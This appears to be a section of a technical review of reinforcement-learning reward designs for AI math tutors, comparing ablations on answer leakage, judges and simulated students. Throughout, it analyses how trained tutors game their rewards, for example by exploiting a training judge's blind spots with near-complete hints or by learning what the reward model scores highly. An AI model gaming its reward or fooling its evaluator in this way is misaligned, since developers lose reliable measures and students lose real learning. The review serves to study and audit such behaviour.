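| Stage | Leakage control | Guidance | Metacognition | Rounds per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, before reinforcement learning | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.9 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without separate normalisation | 74.1 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 16.7 |
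| Each score normalised separately | 84.7 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 16.4 |
| Scores rounded to five values | 84.7 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 15.0 |
| Turn-count penalty added | 89.3 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 6.9 |

Before separate normalisation, training raised metacognition by 33 points while leakage control fell slightly, even though leakage was part of the reward. Separate normalisation then raised leakage control by 10.6 points with almost no change in dialogue length. This fits the swamping explanation, although the ablation results don't include how much each score varied within groups.

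The turn-count penalty slightly lowers a dialogue's score if the dialogue is longer than the shortest completed one in its group. The program has already rounded scores to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the deduction is always too small to lower a score to the next value. For example, eight extra turns lower a score of 0.7 to about 0.685.

This small deduction still halved the length of dialogues, probably because of the normalisation. If all eight dialogues in a group score 0.7 on leakage control, they differ only in the length deduction. Normalisation then amplifies these small differences, as it does with the bonus for ending early, so the leakage score temporarily rewards shorter dialogues.

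Leakage control rose by 4.6 points when dialogues became shorter, perhaps because the tutor had fewer turns to reveal something. Guidance fell by 4.7 points and adaptivity by 3.2. If the reward is based on solve rate, a length penalty could easily increase leakage instead.

Normalising the scores doesn't make leakage more important than the other seven goals. Suppose a dialogue is one standard deviation below the group average on leakage control and only 0.15 above it on each of the other goals. Its combined advantage is (−1 + 7 × 0.15)/8, which is just above zero, so training makes the dialogue slightly more likely. A developer who considers leakage unacceptable would have to give leakage control more weight, which the method allows.

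The same reward model was used to train the tutors and score the ablation, so some of the improvement may come from the tutors learning what it scores highly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played no part in the reward, gave the final tutor 76.5 for leakage control, compared with the reward model's 89.3. The reward model's choices matched those of two teachers in 82% of 300 pairs of dialogues, but the teachers were comparing overall quality, not leakage control specifically.

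### Rewarding the right amount of help

Wei and colleagues train a tutor with UCO, which gives it two rewards after each turn. The progress reward depends on the student's response, and the scaffold reward depends on how much help the tutor gave. UCO adds up these rewards over the dialogue and passes the total to GRPO. It has no penalty for leaks found by a judge.

The scaffold reward uses five levels of hint. The examples for the problem about m are invented.

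| Level | Kind of hint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Metacognitive | "Where did you get stuck?" |
| 1 | Strategic | "Could you avoid solving for m?" |
| 2 | Conceptual | "A root satisfies its equation." |
| 3 | Step-by-step | "Write the equation in m, then move the 7 to the other side." |
| 4 | Example demonstration | The full solution to the problem about r |

After each student message, a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a hint at every level. The program calculates how likely the student is to respond correctly after each hint, finds the most effective level and sets the target one level lower. If the conceptual hint works best, the tutor should give a strategic one, so the student has to do a little more. The idea comes from Vygotsky's Zone of Proximal Development, the range of tasks a learner can manage only with some help.

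A tutor that gives the target level of help earns between 0.5 and 1. Otherwise it loses 0.2 for each level above or below the target. The target is always below the most effective level, unless that level is 0, so it can never be level 4, a full solution to a similar problem. Giving such a solution therefore always lowers the tutor's reward, even though the scale lists it as a legitimate kind of help.

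The rule can still allow leakage, though. More help usually makes a correct reply more likely, so level 4 may often be the most effective, which makes level 3 the target. Step-by-step instructions name the method, which counts as leakage under the rules of Macina and colleagues if the student hasn't attempted anything. The scale also has no level for stating the answer to the student's own problem, so how the rule treats such a message depends on the level the program assigns to it.

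#### Does giving away the answer raise the progress reward?

The progress reward averages two measures, both based on several correct replies that Gemini writes as possible student responses to the tutor's latest message. The first is the probability the student model assigns to the most likely of these replies. The second is how similar in meaning the student's actual reply is to Gemini's replies.

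Both measures depend on what the tutor has just asked. If the tutor asks the student to compare the equation with the expression, the student has to identify m² − 2m to reply correctly, and a weak student may well miss it. If the tutor writes "m² − 2m = 7, so what is m² − 2m + 1?", the student will almost certainly give the correct reply, "8". The near-complete hint therefore raises both measures without improving the student's understanding of the problem.

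The formula for the first measure makes this worse:

f = tanh(2 · log p)

Here p is the probability of the entire reply, and 2 is the published setting. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. A reply with a probability of 5% scores −1.00, one with 50% scores −0.88 and one with 90% scores −0.21. Most full-sentence replies could be worded in many ways, so each has a very low probability and scores close to −1. Only short, predictable replies score noticeably higher, and leading questions produce such replies. The formula also measures the student's state after the tutor's message without subtracting its state before, so it doesn't isolate progress.

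The scaffold reward can outweigh this incentive. The first measure is half of the progress reward and can change it by at most 0.5 per turn, while hitting the target level rather than missing it by one adds at least 0.7. Telling the student the answer may also end the dialogue early, in which case the tutor misses the scaffold rewards from later turns.

#### What the ablation found

Wei and colleagues tested their tutors under the protocol of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, with the same 500 problems, simulated student and leakage judge. They trained the tutors with a different student, Qwen2.5-14B, so the tutors could not have adapted to the test student during training.

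| Tutor | Solve-rate gain (points) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Both rewards | 30.2 | 12.9% |
| Without the scaffold reward | 23.5 | 20.2% |
| Without the progress reward | 28.6 | 15.6% |
| Additive penalty, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |

Removing the scaffold reward raised leakage by 7.3 points, more than sampling error in the test would explain, while removing the progress reward raised it by 2.7 points, which could be noise. The scaffold reward alone performed about as well as the additive penalty, so controlling how much the tutor helps can apparently replace a leakage verdict.

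In practice, the progress reward seems to encourage leakage less than its formula would lead one to expect. A tutor trained on it alone still leaked less than the untrained model. Raising the weight on the probability measure from 0.5 to 0.9 increased leakage from 12.9% to 14.9%, but lowering the weight to 0.1 increased it more, to 16.8%. If near-complete hints were the main way to earn this reward, leakage should have fallen when the weight was lowered.

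A stronger penalty for missing the target level did not help either. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 per level increased leakage from 12.9% to 17.2% and reduced the gain from 30.2 to 26.1 points. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a loss of flexibility. The setting they chose did best on every measure in their sweeps. If they selected settings on the test problems, the 12.9% is probably somewhat too low.

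UCO also takes longer to train, because Gemini has to write replies and hints for every turn. Training took about 112 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 48 hours for the tutor with the additive penalty.

### Rewarding the tutor's private reasoning

Lee and colleagues' reward adds a score for the tutor's private reasoning to the solve rate and the additive penalty. GPT-4o-mini assigns this score by judging whether the tutor thinks about the student's level, plans a teaching strategy, connects concepts and focuses on understanding. The criteria don't include withholding the answer.

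Raising the reasoning score from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the reward, about as much as one more correct attempt out of eight, while avoiding a rejection is worth 0.75.

The researchers trained tutors with two prompts. The plain prompt asks the tutor to guide the student without revealing the answer. The other adds the mathematician George Pólya's four steps for solving problems: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry it out and look back.

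| Tutor | Reasoning rewarded | Solve-rate gain (points) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without reasoning, plain prompt | No | 12.0 | 30.0% |
| Reasoning model, plain prompt | No | 28.1 | 18.0% |
| Reasoning model, plain prompt | Yes | 28.4 | 18.2% |
| Reasoning model, Pólya prompt | No | 27.5 | 21.4% |
| Reasoning model, Pólya prompt | Yes | 29.4 | 17.2% |

With the plain prompt, rewarding the reasoning made no difference to leakage. With the Pólya prompt, leakage fell by 4.2 points, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the reward works best in combination with that prompt. But adding the Pólya prompt had raised leakage by 3.4 points, so most of the reduction only undid this increase. The tutor with both additions leaked just 0.8 points less than the tutor with neither. Each figure comes from a single training run, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

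The much larger difference between the first two rows doesn't show that reasoning prevents leaks either, because the tutors start from different models. The tutor without reasoning also seems to have learned very little, since its results are almost the same as those of untrained Qwen2.5-7B in the evaluation by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. Their training with the same λ cut leakage to 10.6%. The two studies used different judges, but a weak baseline would make every other row look better.

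A tutor can also write thoughtful reasoning and then reveal the answer. The score covers only the reasoning, and the reward has no term for whether the message follows the plan. GPT-4o-mini judged both the training dialogues and the final test, so the tutor may partly have learned what this judge scores highly. Macina and colleagues instead remove the private reasoning before their judges read the dialogue, so only what the tutor tells the student can affect the reward.

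### When a direct penalty helps

A leakage penalty is most useful when giving away the answer would otherwise earn a high reward. The solve-rate reward of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues has this problem, and leakage reached 89.5% without a penalty. HeuristicEdu rewards demanding and engaging questions, so there was much less leakage for a penalty to prevent. It got better results without the penalty, but even if a larger test confirms them, they are no reason to remove the penalty from a reward based on student success.

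To check whether the reward needs a leakage term, a developer can score the sorted sample dialogues from the previous section with that term switched off. If the dialogues in which the tutor tells the answer score higher, the reward needs something to counteract that. If the dialogues in which the tutor guides the student already score higher, a penalty adds the judge's mistakes to the reward and may bring little benefit.

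A leakage term isn't enough if it rarely changes which dialogues in a group get the higher advantage. PEARL's leakage score had no visible benefit until the researchers normalised it separately. In HeuristicEdu, a slightly more demanding question could offset the penalty for naming a key term. A pass-or-fail condition, which Macina and colleagues use, avoids this kind of trade-off but makes the tutor depend even more on the judge's accuracy.

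UCO's scaffold reward is a possible alternative for developers who don't trust a single verdict on leakage. It penalises both too much and too little help, so a tutor can't improve its score just by saying less. However, its advantage over the additive penalty was small. It also requires a reliable measure of how much each message gives away, which is much the same problem a leakage judge has to solve.

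## Changing the student's test so that telling earns nothing

A leakage penalty has to outweigh any reward the tutor gets for revealing the answer. Macina and colleagues tried to remove that reward with EDUARDO, which tests the student on a problem it hasn't seen and hides everything the tutor wrote. If the tutor revealed the answer to the original problem, the student can't see it during the test, and it would usually be wrong for the new problem.

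This was not enough, so the reward also has two gates, which give a dialogue a fixed low reward if the tutor reveals the solution or makes a factual error. Four tutors, ranging from 4 to 27 billion parameters, used the same settings.

### Writing the new problem

Almost every tutored problem has a near-transfer variant, which should need the same method but has different numbers and sometimes a different story. For example, the variant of the problem about m is the problem about r, whose answer is 14. The tutor never sees the variant, so it can't coach the student on those numbers.

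Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the variants from BigMath problems, and a program checked them:

1. Gemini rewrites the problem, keeping the structure of the solution and choosing numbers that give a clean answer of the same kind.
2. In a fresh context, without the intended answer, Gemini solves its own variant. The program keeps the variant only if the two answers match, and allows up to three further attempts.
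3. Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed student, tries the original and the variant 16 times each without tutoring.
4. The program rejects the variant if the student solves it more than 75% of the time, or if the two solve rates differ by more than 0.375 (six attempts out of 16).

This produced a valid variant for 98.8% of the problems. In the released training data, the student solves 28.9% of the originals and 28.0% of the variants, so the variants are about as hard on average. Difficulty matches less closely within individual pairs, with a correlation of about 0.65.

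None of these checks directly tests whether the variant needs the same method. Some pairs also share intermediate results. One problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and its variant asks the same about 34,034. The numbers are 5 × 17,017 and 2 × 17,017, so four of their five prime factors are the same. A student that has written down the factors of 85,085 already has four of the five it needs for the test, whether it found them or copied them from the tutor.

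For the 1.2% of problems without a valid variant, the program tests the student on the original problem. The student can then earn full marks again with an answer it copied into its own message, and only the gates discourage the tutor from giving it that answer to copy.

### Hiding the tutor's messages

When the dialogue ends, the program replaces each tutor message with "(hidden)" and keeps the student's messages. The turns still alternate, so the student model receives a familiar format, and a lower score should reflect the missing content rather than a strange transcript. The student model then writes 16 independent solutions to the variant. A typical run of 25,600 dialogues needs about 410,000 solutions.

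The student takes the test with its own turns from the dialogue but not the tutor's. The idea draws on research finding that people retain more of what they produce than of what they read, but the effect here is more mechanical because the student keeps only the text it produced.

If the student repeats the tutor's explanation, the explanation stays available during the test even though the tutor's words are hidden. The rule against dictated speech covers only repetition that the tutor asks for, but language models often repeat things unprompted. When the student does this, the tutor loses reward only if the leakage judge flags the tutor's original message.

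### What telling is worth under each test

The table shows how the student could use different parts of a dialogue about m in four versions of the test. Its entries follow from how the tests work, not from measurements, and it leaves out the gates.

| Text in the dialogue | Same problem, tutor visible | Same problem, tutor hidden | New problem, tutor visible | New problem, tutor hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
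| Tutor states "8" | Copy | No use | No use | No use |
| Student repeats "8" | Copy | Copy | No use | No use |
| Tutor explains the full solution | Copy | No use | Adapt | No use |
| Student repeats the explanation | Copy | Copy | Adapt | Adapt |
| Tutor solves a different problem with the same structure | Adapt | No use | Adapt | No use |
| Student applies that solution to m in its own words | Copy | Copy | Adapt | Adapt |

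The tutor can still earn reward for an answer the student echoed if the test hides the tutor's messages but keeps the same problem, or for any full explanation if the test changes the problem but leaves those messages visible. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues make neither change, so telling earns reward in every row of the table.

With both changes, the tutor earns reward for working through an analogous problem only if the student applies it. But the tutor still earns reward under every test when the student repeats its explanation, so it could still end up dictating the method instead of helping the student find it.

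### From test score to reward

EDUARDO measures gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before), if the solve rate rises

gain = after − before, if it falls or stays the same

Suppose the student solves a variant in 4 of 16 attempts without tutoring and in 7 of 16 after the dialogue. Its solve rate rises from 0.25 to 0.4375, an increase of 0.1875 out of a possible 0.75, so the gain is 0.1875/0.75 = 0.25.

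The program measures the "before" rate when it builds the dataset, so the tutor can't inflate the gain by making the student look weak at the start. The measurement is noisy, though. A student with a true solve rate of 0.25 has about an 8% chance of getting seven or more attempts right without having learned anything.

Dividing by the room for improvement gives hard and easy problems equal weight, but it magnifies the effect of luck on the easy ones. If the student starts at 0.75, one extra correct attempt gives a gain of 0.25, while one fewer gives only −0.0625. A tutor that had no effect would therefore average a gain of about 0.13 on such a problem, compared with about 0.01 on one that starts at 0.25. This bias slightly inflates average gains, but it doesn't favour any dialogue over others on the same problem because they all share it.

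The program then reduces positive gains if the tutor writes too much. Each message has a budget of 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the private reasoning before it has a separate budget of 512. Text in a message twice as long as its budget counts for half, so if every message had 300 tokens, the gain of 0.25 would earn 0.125. This discourages long worked examples but not short messages that reveal the solution, such as "The answer is 8."

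Finally, the two judges described earlier, one for handing over the solution and one for factual correctness, decide whether the dialogue passes.

| Judges' decision | Student's gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | Positive | The gain, reduced for length |
| Both accept | Zero or negative | The gain |
| Either rejects | Any | −0.2 |

The dialogue in the example earns 0.25 if it passes and stays within budget, and −0.2 if it fails either gate. This works like the hard penalty described earlier with λ = 0.2, so the tutor again learns nothing from a group in which the judges reject every dialogue. Macina and colleagues train with groups of 16 dialogues instead of eight, which makes a fully rejected group less likely. They also use DPPO, a variant of GRPO, because it is more stable over long dialogues.

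### When a rejected dialogue earns more than an accepted one

A dialogue that passes both gates can still earn less than the fixed reward of −0.2. Suppose the student solves 8 of 16 attempts before the dialogue and 4 of 16 after it, and the tutor neither leaks the answer nor makes a mistake. The dialogue passes both gates and earns −0.25. If the tutor had stated the answer and failed a gate, the dialogue would have earned −0.2, so training would favour leaking the answer in this case.

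This can happen only if the student loses at least four correct attempts, because losing three lowers the solve rate by just 0.1875. It can't happen if the student began with fewer than four correct attempts, and the median variant in the training data starts with three. Chance alone can sometimes cause it, since a student whose true solve rate stays at 0.5 will get four or fewer attempts right about 4% of the time.

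The formula's ordering doesn't quite fit Macina and colleagues' description of the gates as constraints rather than penalties to weigh against learning, though one could defend it on the ground that confusing a student badly is worse than giving away an answer. A reward of −0.8 for rejected dialogues would always place them last, since no variant starts above 0.75. The developer could instead limit negative gains to −0.19, which keeps the rewards closer together but no longer separates moderate harm from severe harm.

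### Leaving out one part at a time

To find out what each part does, Macina and colleagues trained the 4B tutor three more times, leaving out a different part each time. They ran all four tutors on 494 problems and gave the student the full test, in which it solves a new problem without seeing the tutor's messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in the reward, judged the leakage. The last column comes from a separate test on MathDial conversations, in which a scoring model compared the tutor's next message with the human teacher's.

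| Training | Gain on new problem | Gain on tutored problem | Leakage | Preferred to human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 0.37 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 0.38 | 61% | 65% |
| Without near transfer | 0.23 | 0.40 | 47% | 56% |
| Without masking | 0.24 | 0.39 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The four tutors' gains on the new problem are indistinguishable, since each has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.04. Their leakage rates differ by far more than the sampling error of about four points, and one tutor gave away the solution twice as often as another. A developer who measured only the student's gain would have missed this difference.

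The low leakage without masking is misleading. In that run, 27% of the tutor's messages reached the student empty because the tutor used up its word limit on private reasoning, and 40% of the dialogues were cut off at the length limit. With the full method, the figures were 4% and 11%. An empty message can't leak the answer, and a dialogue that is cut off gives the tutor fewer chances to reveal it. The run therefore gives no evidence that masking increases or reduces leakage.

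Macina and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the ablation. They used one random seed, one model size and one saved checkpoint for each version. The confidence intervals account for variation from the choice of test problems, but not from retraining the same version. They conclude that the ablation identifies which behaviours each part affects but does not show that each part is necessary.

### Why the tutor kept telling

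Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, even though the student gained no more from this than from guidance. Macina and colleagues explain that the student's gain is about 0.24 whether it constructs the answer or copies it, so telling and guiding earn the same reward. The language model already tends to answer questions, and equal rewards don't train it to stop. The gates reduced this tendency by lowering the reward for telling.

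Under the new test, telling no longer earned more than teaching, but it still earned as much. The student's own attempts and restating, described earlier, probably helped.

Two details make "neutral" less certain. Most of the untrained 4B model's messages were empty, so its tendency to tell is unknown. The 61% could reflect a tendency the model already had, which became visible once its messages had content, or training could have increased it. Telling may also have earned slightly more reward through the length discount. The tutor without gates averaged 398 tokens of private reasoning per message, under the budget of 512, while the tutor with gates averaged 544. The gains in the table don't include that discount.

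The penalty is much easier to set when hinting and guiding produce equal gains. The numerator in the earlier formula for the λ at which guiding overtakes hinting becomes zero, so any penalty works if the judge rejects hints more often. Suppose both produce a gain of 0.24, λ is 0.2, and the judge rejects 25% of near-complete hints and 5% of guided dialogues. The average reward is then 0.75 × 0.24 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.13 for hinting and about 0.22 for guiding. This wide range of workable penalties may be why one setting worked for every model size.

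A blind spot in the judge also does less damage under EDUARDO's test. If the judge rejects hints and guidance equally often, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor hints, but it doesn't remove them either. With the full method, the 4B tutor still leaked in 31% of dialogues.

The run without near transfer supports this account. It kept the gates and the mask but tested the student on the tutored problem, where the student gets full marks for giving the answer in their own words. Leakage rose to 47%, although the tutor still lost reward whenever the training judge detected a leak. In Macina and colleagues' figures, the choice of test problem seems to affect whether the tutor tells, by about 17 points compared with 30 for the gates. They nevertheless summarise the ablation by saying that the gates determine whether the tutor tells, while the test shapes how it teaches.

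The ablation removed both gates at once, so the 30-point difference reflects their combined effect. The factual gate may account for some of the difference, because it also rejects tutors that ask for repetition or never engage with the problem.

### Independent work disappears

EDUARDO's reward isn't tied to any particular teaching technique, so Macina and colleagues examined which ones the 27B tutor had learned. They categorized its moves in 100 short simulated continuations of real tutoring sessions, using a list of 13 tutor moves from *When Help is Unhelpful*, a study by Zhang, Ross and colleagues of when tutors should support students and when they should challenge them. Requests to explain or justify an answer rose from 9.0% of moves before training to 21.8% after, while supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2% and asking for independent work fell to zero.

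The last move is for the tutor to step back and let the student attempt or finish the task alone. Zhang and colleagues quote an experienced teacher on a session where a student expected to manage a problem without help, but the tutor led the student through every step with guiding questions. The teacher objected that the student lost the chance to make sense of the work alone, and that the tutor couldn't find out what the student understood.

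Macina and colleagues attribute the loss to the length of a training episode. When the tutor steps back, the student comes to need less help over several problems, but each dialogue covers only one problem before the test begins. The student's struggle therefore counts against the tutor, and the episode ends before the benefit appears.

This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. A student working alone on the tutored problem also writes its own reasoning, which the mask leaves in place. The choice of problems could also matter, since it leaves out the easy ones. The teachers in the study by Zhang and colleagues saw a reason to demand more when, for example, a student had been answering correctly for a while. EDUARDO's tutor would rarely have met a student in that position. Training on some easier problems, or on several related problems in a row, would help separate the two explanations.

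Guiding questions increased more than any other tutor move. Zhang and colleagues define this category as leading questions and step-by-step prompts that funnel the student towards an answer, so the increase is not clearly an improvement. In one published transcript, a student has to find the third term of a sequence that starts 2, 6 and triples each time. The trained tutor asks for the second term, then for the rule, and then what to do with 6. The tutor reveals nothing new, because the problem states the rule, but the student only has to do one multiplication and never has to decide how to proceed.

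### Replacing the one frozen student

EDUARDO trains every tutor against the same frozen student, and Macina and colleagues warn that a tutor may overfit to that student's particular failures. The finding that telling is neutral could also depend on this choice of student. A student that restated less of what the tutor said would bring less of a leaked solution into the test, and telling would then earn less reward than guiding.

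*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated students by training a small model on many real learners' records and then specialising it to one person. In chess, these simulators predicted a player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted to imitate the player.

They also used a simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor comments on a position in which a real player made a bad move, and the simulated player then chooses again in the same position. The reward depends on how much the move improved, as measured by a chess engine. Chess players found no misleading errors in 90.5% of this tutor's responses, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

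But the simulated player faces the same position with the tutor's comment in view, so this part of the reward favours naming the best move. Separate scores for teaching style and accurate board descriptions reduce the reward for poor comments, and the style score may discourage some telling. This tutor, too, trained against only one frozen student, a simulator built from the pooled records.

These simulators may also be too easy to teach. The chess records contain real players' mistakes, but a language model wrote the guidance and the engine supplied the corrected move. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the simulators to find the right move after guidance, rather than to react as real players would, and the simulators found it 91% of the time. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem in their simulated students, which learned unnaturally well even when given a description of the real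 student's behaviour. To combine realistic students with EDUARDO's test, a developer would need records of how real learners did on a new problem after tutoring.

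## Auditing a trained tutor

Training pushes a tutor towards dialogues that the judge used in training accepts, so a low leakage rate from that judge is weak evidence that the tutor has stopped giving solutions away. An audit should use measurements that played no part in training. A stricter judge is the easiest to start with, because the developer can run it on existing dialogues.

### Judging the tutor again

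Untrained Qwen2.5-7B leaked the answer in 29.3% of dialogues according to Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, and in 92.9% (95% confidence interval 90.7% to 95.1%) according to Macina and colleagues. Both groups used the same model weights, so the 64-point gap comes entirely from how they ran and judged the dialogues. In *MisconceptDialogue*, which also tested Qwen2.5-7B as a tutor, the model revealed the answer in only 6.9% of dialogues.

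Macina and colleagues also tested TutorRL-7B, a trained tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' project released. It leaked in 82.8% of dialogues (79.4% to 86.0%). In the original paper, the tutors trained with a penalty leaked in 3.4% to 25.1% of dialogues.

It is unclear which of those tutors TutorRL-7B is. Macina and colleagues don't give its λ, and the Hugging Face model card for its sister model, *TutorRL-7B-think*, doesn't list it either. TutorRL-7B used no private reasoning in the new evaluation, which suggests that it isn't one of the variants with thinking. It could still be any of the additive runs or one of two hard runs, so the exact change in its leakage rate between the two judges is unknown.

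Several other things differ between the two evaluations.

| | Dinucu-Jianu et al. | Macina et al. |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemma3-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Main test for leakage | Too much revealed too early | Answer before the student has it, key method before any attempt, or the complete path |
| Judge sees the correct answer | No | Yes |
| Tutor's instructions | Never reveal the answer | Also get an attempt first, and withhold the method until then |
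| Most tutor messages per dialogue | About 8 | 11 |
| Problems | 500 | 494, apparently from the same 500 |

Macina and colleagues publish only one set of leakage rules, so in the entries on their judge we assume that Gemini used the same rules and information as their training judge.

Longer dialogues explain little of the gap. If leaks were spread evenly over eight messages and 29.3% of dialogues contained one, extending every dialogue to eleven messages would raise the rate to about 38%. The second evaluation also gives the tutor stricter instructions, which should reduce leakage if the model follows them, although TutorRL-7B was not trained with them. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the judge and its rules.

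In one of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' examples, the vectors (x − 1, 2) and (4, y) are perpendicular, and the student must find the minimum of 9^x + 3^y. In its first message, the tutor asks for a relationship between x and y and adds that the dot product of perpendicular vectors is zero. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues caption this as an example with no solution leak. A judge following Macina and colleagues' rules could reject it, because the tutor supplies a key formula before the student has tried anything. I would call it borderline, since the student still has to find the minimum, which is the harder part.

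The stricter judge found leaks in only 8.9% of dialogues with Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and larger model without tutor training. This shows that a tutor can satisfy the judge's rules, although TutorRL-7B mostly does not.

The tutor may have learned to replace stated answers with hints that its training judge accepted. Or it may always have named methods too early, and training never discouraged this because the judge allowed it. Telling these apart would require running both judges on the same dialogues from before and after training, which neither group reports doing.

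Auditors can also use a second judge to confirm an improvement. Chang and colleagues scored PEARL's leakage control, again out of 100, with both the reward model used in training and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Tutor | PEARL's reward model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B before training | 63.8 | 41.1 |
| PEARL, after training | 89.3 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.9 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.9 | 80.4 |

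Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores were lower for every tutor but showed a larger improvement from training, 35.4 points instead of 25.5. PEARL's progress on leakage therefore doesn't depend on using its own reward model as the judge. The second judge isn't fully independent, though, because Chang and colleagues trained the reward model on labels from Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model in the same series. The two may make the same mistakes, so a judge from another company would be a better test.

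The choice of judge also changes the comparison with other tutors. PEARL leads GPT-5.1 by 4 points when scored by its own reward model and by 25 when scored by Gemini. But when experienced teachers compared whole dialogues without knowing which model produced them, they preferred GPT-5.1 in 52% of pairs and PEARL in 38%. The teachers were judging overall quality, and apparently GPT-5.1's other strengths mattered more to them than its leaks.

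### Reading the dialogues

The most informative dialogues to read are those on which two judges disagree. Suppose the training judge rejects 10 of 100 dialogues and a stricter judge rejects those 10 and 73 others. If the tutor mentions the method early in most of the 73, the developer has to decide whether that is acceptable teaching. If most contain questions like "What is 7 + 1?", the tutor is exploiting a weakness in the training judge. Sorting the untrained model's dialogues the same way would show whether training made such questions more common.

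The developer should also read a random sample of dialogues that both judges accept, because the judges may miss the same faults. A sample of fifty has a 92% chance of including a fault at least once if it occurs in 5% of accepted dialogues, but only a 40% chance if it occurs in 1%.

Borderline cases need more than one reader. In *MisconceptDialogue*, three annotators rated whether students had understood, and average pairwise agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.51 on clear dialogues and 0.55 on borderline ones. The annotators couldn't see the automatic judges' verdicts, which is good practice, but the interface told them which model was tutoring. Chang and colleagues hid the models' names from their teachers and randomised the order of the dialogues. An audit should do the same, since someone who knows which tutor was trained with the leakage penalty may read its hints more charitably.

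### Measuring the student's share of the work

A tutor can avoid every prohibited disclosure and still leave the student little to do. To monitor this during development, Macina and colleagues had a separate judge score how much of the work the student did independently. They don't publish those scores, but they publish a related 1-to-5 rating of teaching quality. A dialogue can receive a 5 only if, among other things, the tutor reveals no key intermediate result before the student derives it. TutorRL-7B averaged 2.26, compared with 1.92 for untrained Qwen2.5-7B and 4.50 for the 27B EDUARDO tutor.

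A developer could get a more concrete measure by listing the steps in a reference solution and recording who first wrote each one. The developer could also record separately who decided to take each step, because a student can do every calculation without making any of the decisions, as in the three-question funnel described earlier for the problem about m. Nobody seems to have published such counts for a trained tutor.

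The student's test result is a less direct measure, and it depends heavily on how the test is scored. In *MisconceptDialogue*, five open models tutored GPT-5-mini, which played a student with a particular misconception and then attempted a new problem. The researchers scored the same 2,250 dialogues in several ways.

| Scoring method | Students counted as successful |
|---|---|
| Exact match with the correct answer | 42.1% |
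| Number extracted from the reply, with some tolerance | 45.8% |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as judge | 78.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.4% |

Switching from exact match to the GPT-5-mini judge raised success by 39.2 points, while changing the tutor shifted it by at most 6.6 points under that judge. The judge passed 949 dialogues that exact match failed. In 222 of them, the looser numerical check also found the correct answer, so exact match had rejected the student because of formatting. In the other 727, the judge gave credit for a paraphrase or for sound reasoning.

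On 100 clear dialogues, human annotators counted 88% of students as successful, close to the GPT-5-mini judge's 89% and far above the 52% from exact match. This supports using a language model to assess understanding, but the judge may be a poor choice for detecting the effects of leakage. Its prompt contains the student's answer to the new problem but not the preceding dialogue, so its verdict can't distinguish a student who worked out the reasoning from one who repeated the tutor's explanation.

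Even a high success rate under a good criterion may have little to do with the tutor. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately gave tutors the wrong diagnosis of the student's misconception. Students succeeded in 80.8% of cases, compared with 76.6% when the diagnosis was right, a difference that could be due to chance. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or this simulated student may recover after almost any reasonable tutoring. In the second case, the success rate would reveal little about a tutor.

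### Changing the student

A trained tutor may have adapted to the habits of one simulated student. Chang and colleagues checked for this by pairing PEARL with the simulated students from MathDial and from SocraticLM, an earlier tutoring model. With each of these students, leakage control improved by about 21 points over the untrained model, compared with 25.5 points with PEARL's own student. Most of the improvement therefore carried over, at least as measured by PEARL's reward model, which scored all three comparisons.

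Both tutors also scored higher on leakage control with the borrowed students than with PEARL's own. In a separate comparison, the borrowed students gave correct answers more often and asked for help less often, so they may have given the tutors fewer chances to leak answers. A leakage rate measured with a capable, cooperative student could look better for the same reason.

TutorMoments, the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, uses a different student and measures something different. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which helped develop it, objects that most tutoring benchmarks reward a single behaviour, such as never giving away the answer, regardless of what the student needs at that moment. TutorMoments resumes real tutoring sessions partway through and scores, among other things, whether the tutor avoids helping too much.

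Macina and colleagues ran the 27B EDUARDO tutor on 100 of these sessions, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the student and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. They used a plain prompt and then one that stated the benchmark's scoring criteria. The scores below measure how well the tutor avoided over-helping, where 1 is best.

| Tutor | Plain prompt | Prompt with the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 0.52 | 0.81 |
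| EDUARDO-27B, after training | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Training raised the score under the plain prompt from 0.52 to 0.76. A developer who looked only at leakage would have missed this change, because the leakage rate in the main evaluation was almost the same before training (8.9%) and after (9.3%).

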